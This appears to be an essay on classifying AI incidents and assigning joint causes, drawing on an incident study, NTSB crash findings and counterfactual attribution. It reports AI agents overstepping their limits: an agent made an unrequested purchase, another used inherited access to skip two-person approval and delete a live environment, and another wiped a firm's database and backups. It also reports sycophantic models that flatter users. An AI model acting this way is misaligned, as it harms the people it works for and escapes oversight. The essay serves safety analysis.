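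Later evidence supports the general mechanism. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The study concerned personal advice and did not train any models, but it shows why a company that follows its users' ratings could make a sycophantic product.

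These findings also make the DeepMind division harder to apply. A probe is a tool that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. An earlier probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on the RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. Perhaps the model's internal activity contained no information that its programs were wrong, or perhaps the probe could not find it. Without a way to tell which, nobody can say with confidence whether such an error is a mistake or misalignment.

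### Twelve failures in 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies what went wrong between the system and the people who used or encountered it, and avoids the question of what the model knew.

The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched for AI agents by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and checked the news reports behind 950 records. They rejected 255 for reasons such as the system not being an agent or not having caused a failure. The remaining 695 incidents span 2016 to 2026. Their broad definition of an agent includes chatbots such as ChatGPT.

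They then described what broke down in each case and grouped similar descriptions into 12 failure modes. They also recorded whether the system had low autonomy, with a person involved at each step, or high autonomy, with the system taking the lead.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
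| | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Agent goes beyond the task | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| | Permissions extend beyond their purpose | 16 | 28 |
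| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

One incident can have several failure modes, so nobody had to decide which failure mattered most. The table contains 1,142 labels, or about 1.6 per incident. The mode names mostly avoid blaming anyone. For example, Deloitte's report with invented references is classed as an error that nobody noticed in time, which leaves open whether the model, Deloitte's staff or the government department should have caught it.

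The labels also seem fairly reliable. When two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes and was 0.95 for autonomy, where 1 is perfect. But they had developed the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so outsiders working from the written definitions might agree less.

The modes are weaker at recording what the user did wrong. Several definitions begin with users "not being able to" see, trace or control something, and no mode specifically covers users who could have checked but chose not to. An error that a lawyer could have found in a minute gets the same label as one that no reader could have spotted. This avoids unfair blame, but researchers who want to know whether better checking would have helped have to go back to the reports.

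### Does the deployment configuration cause the failure?

Wang and colleagues argue that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how the agent is configured for deployment, as well as on the model. They mention a journalist who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking. If Operator had only been able to search and report, the same misunderstanding would have produced a list of eggs instead of a purchase.

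An agent's configuration can also defeat a safeguard that seems sound. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt the environment, taking down a service in mainland China for about 13 hours. A more capable model might have chosen a less destructive fix, but the agent could not have done this damage without the engineer's access.

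These cases make the argument plausible. Part of it is true almost by definition, since whether a user can stop or undo an action depends on how someone set up the system. It is harder to tell how much of the harm a different configuration would have prevented. The study did not test this by giving one model the same task under different configurations, though Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators do so.

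All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, so the researchers conclude that greater autonomy mostly changes the form a failure takes. They acknowledge that this result partly reflects their method. Almost two thirds of the incidents involved systems with low autonomy, so the categories were likely to suit those incidents. The more autonomous systems were also mostly newer, so differences between the two groups might come from better models or from changes in what journalists report.

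The counts come from publicised cases, so they don't estimate how often each failure happens. These cases probably include too many severe harms, consumer products and stories in English, and too few errors that companies caught internally. The search also missed some public cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, 23 qualified. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all qualifying incidents. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the omissions matter more for the counts than for the categories.

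### The crash near Williston

Accident investigators recorded joint causes long before anyone built an AI incident database. One example is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Wang and colleagues report that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and that the driver had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

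In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates major transport accidents, named the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because the design let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

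The NTSB connected two of the three causes by finding that the design had contributed to the overreliance. This is more informative than a list, because a reader who sees "driver overreliance" and "permissive design" listed separately could take them for unrelated faults. Investigators need to make the same kind of connection when a chatbot's training has made its wrong answers more persuasive.

The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to monitor drivers' attention. These are two of the three safeguards that the claimants in the Miami trial said Autopilot still lacked in 2019. The NTSB cannot force a company to follow its recommendations, so a good account of joint causes does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

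In January 2017 another federal agency, the road safety regulator NHTSA, had closed its own investigation of the same crash without identifying a defect in Autopilot. The two agencies' findings differ but are compatible, because a design can contribute to a crash without meeting a regulator's standard for a defect. But someone who read only NHTSA's conclusion could easily have thought that the driver was the only cause.

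*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) applies the idea of connected causes to AI at work more generally. It describes four stages of collaboration (dividing up the task, working together, giving feedback and long-term adoption) and how a problem at one stage leads to another later. For example, if nobody has made clear who decides what, people may become passive monitors, lose track of the situation and miss errors. Ahmed and colleagues drew these connections from a review of research in several fields and leave testing them to future studies.

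### One deletion under several schemes

Applying these approaches to the same incident makes their differences easier to see. In 2026 a coding agent made by Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment for the firm PocketOS. According to Wang and colleagues, it used an access token, a digital key for software, to delete the firm's live database and all the backups stored with it. This took about nine seconds. The token belonged to an account with Railway, a cloud-hosting company. The token's stated purpose was to manage internet domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data, which was not obvious.

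If a scheme allows only one responsible entity, an annotator would probably record "AI", since the agent chose and ran the command. The annotator could also defend "human", because people created the token and decided where to keep the backups. Neither label shows which of the four companies needs to change something.

A scheme for technical causes could record a destructive command, a token with too many permissions and backups that the same command could delete. An engineer could work from that list, but it would omit any decision by a manager to let an agent work unsupervised.

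Under DeepMind's distinction, the deletion is a mistake if the agent did not realise what the command would do, and misalignment if it did. The agent's later statement, "I violated every principle I was given," is weak evidence that it knew, because a language model can produce an apology that fits the conversation whether or not the apology describes what led to the action.

Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate "no time to intervene". Other modes in their list would also fit, since the agent went beyond its task and the token allowed more than its purpose required. "No effective repair" would apply too, unless PocketOS could recover the data from elsewhere. Together these labels describe the incident well, but they do not connect each problem to a company.

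Counterfactual questions do make that connection, by asking what would have happened if each party had acted differently.

| Party | A change it could have made | Would the change have saved the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop before destructive commands | Yes, if the training had worked in this case |
| Cursor | Make a person confirm every deletion | Yes, if that person had understood the request and refused |
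| Railway | Limit the token to managing domains | Yes, unless the agent had found another token |
| Railway | Store backups where the token could not reach them | The live database would still have gone, but PocketOS could have restored it |
| PocketOS | Keep the token away from the agent | Yes, unless the agent had found another token |
| PocketOS | Keep a recent copy with another provider | As above, PocketOS could have restored the data |

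Each of the four companies could probably have prevented the loss, but that does not make them equally to blame. PocketOS might not have known what the token could do, and whether it should have known depends on what Railway told its customers. "Overreliance" is also a poor description, because nobody had time to check the deletion. The only checks that could have helped were of the token and the backups, before the agent started.

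If the aim is to prevent a repeat, Railway looks like the best place to start. A limit on its tokens would protect all its customers, whichever AI model or coding agent they used, even when nobody was paying attention. It would not protect customers of other hosting companies, so Cursor's confirmation step would still be worth having.

### Comparing the ways to record a joint cause

Incidents are easiest to count when each record names a single primary cause. Each incident appears once, the percentages add up to 100, and a trend fits on a simple chart. But the annotator has to discard the other causes, and no one can recover them from the record later. If the record keeps several labels, an analyst can still derive a primary cause from them.

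Giving an incident several labels may also be more reliable than choosing one. Annotators can usually agree more easily that an incident involved a late warning than that the late warning mattered most. Agreement on the Carnegie Mellon modes was at least 0.74, compared with 0.67 when Jiao and colleagues chose one main type of failure for each incident involving children. The two studies used different incidents, categories and annotators, so the difference is only weak evidence that several labels are more reliable. The main drawback is that a long list of labels can make every cause look equally important.

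Counterfactual fields are the most useful to safety engineers because each answer describes a possible safeguard. They are also the hardest to fill in from news reports, so annotators would need an "unknown" option. Annotators would also need a rule about which alternatives to consider, since PocketOS, for example, could have avoided the deletion by never using an AI agent. Limiting the questions to safeguards that were available and affordable at the time seems sensible, although people will disagree about what was affordable. I know of no study that measures how well annotators agree on such questions.

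Classifying an incident by who can prevent a repeat leads most directly to action, but it requires a judgement about responsibility that experts in the Delphi study had trouble making. They rated how responsible seven types of organisation or person were for addressing each risk, and agreed most about who had the most responsibility and less about those in the middle. Saeri and colleagues think much of this disagreement is about values, such as how much responsibility belongs to distant causes, so more data would not resolve it. The study also combined obligation, ability and causal influence in one score, which hides cases where the organisation that caused a problem is not the one best able to fix it.

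For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. That may be right overall, but it would be a poor guide to the PocketOS case because it would rank Anthropic and a regulator ahead of Railway, whose token was probably the simplest thing to fix. On overreliance, one expert similarly argued that companies that buy a model can ignore even effective safeguards from its developer, and are then responsible themselves.

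Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many parties can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody takes responsibility. Any record with several causes carries this risk. Anthropic could blame the token, Railway the agent, Cursor the missing backup, and PocketOS all three. A single label would avoid this, but it would excuse the other three companies, each of which could have prevented the loss.

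A better solution is to record all the causes of a harm but make one organisation responsible for each remedy. The NTSB does something close to this. It named several causes of the Williston crash, but it addresses each recommendation to particular organisations and keeps a public record of their replies. For PocketOS, the record could make Railway responsible for restricting its tokens, Cursor for requiring confirmation before deletions, PocketOS for keeping a separate backup and Anthropic for testing how its models handle destructive commands. Each company would remain responsible for its remedy even if another company was also at fault.

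Asking the counterfactual questions and naming remedies would take too long for every one of the more than 1,500 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors could give every incident several labels and save those further steps for incidents that were severe or keep recurring. The labels should include at least one for the user's part and one for the deployment configuration, with a way to show that one cause contributed to another.

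An AI incident database would still lack two of the NTSB's advantages. The NTSB can demand evidence, whereas the database's editors mostly depend on news reports. US law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's reports as evidence, so a company risks less when a report candidly describes its part in an accident. Without similar protection, a company that gave an AI incident database its logs might be helping someone sue it.
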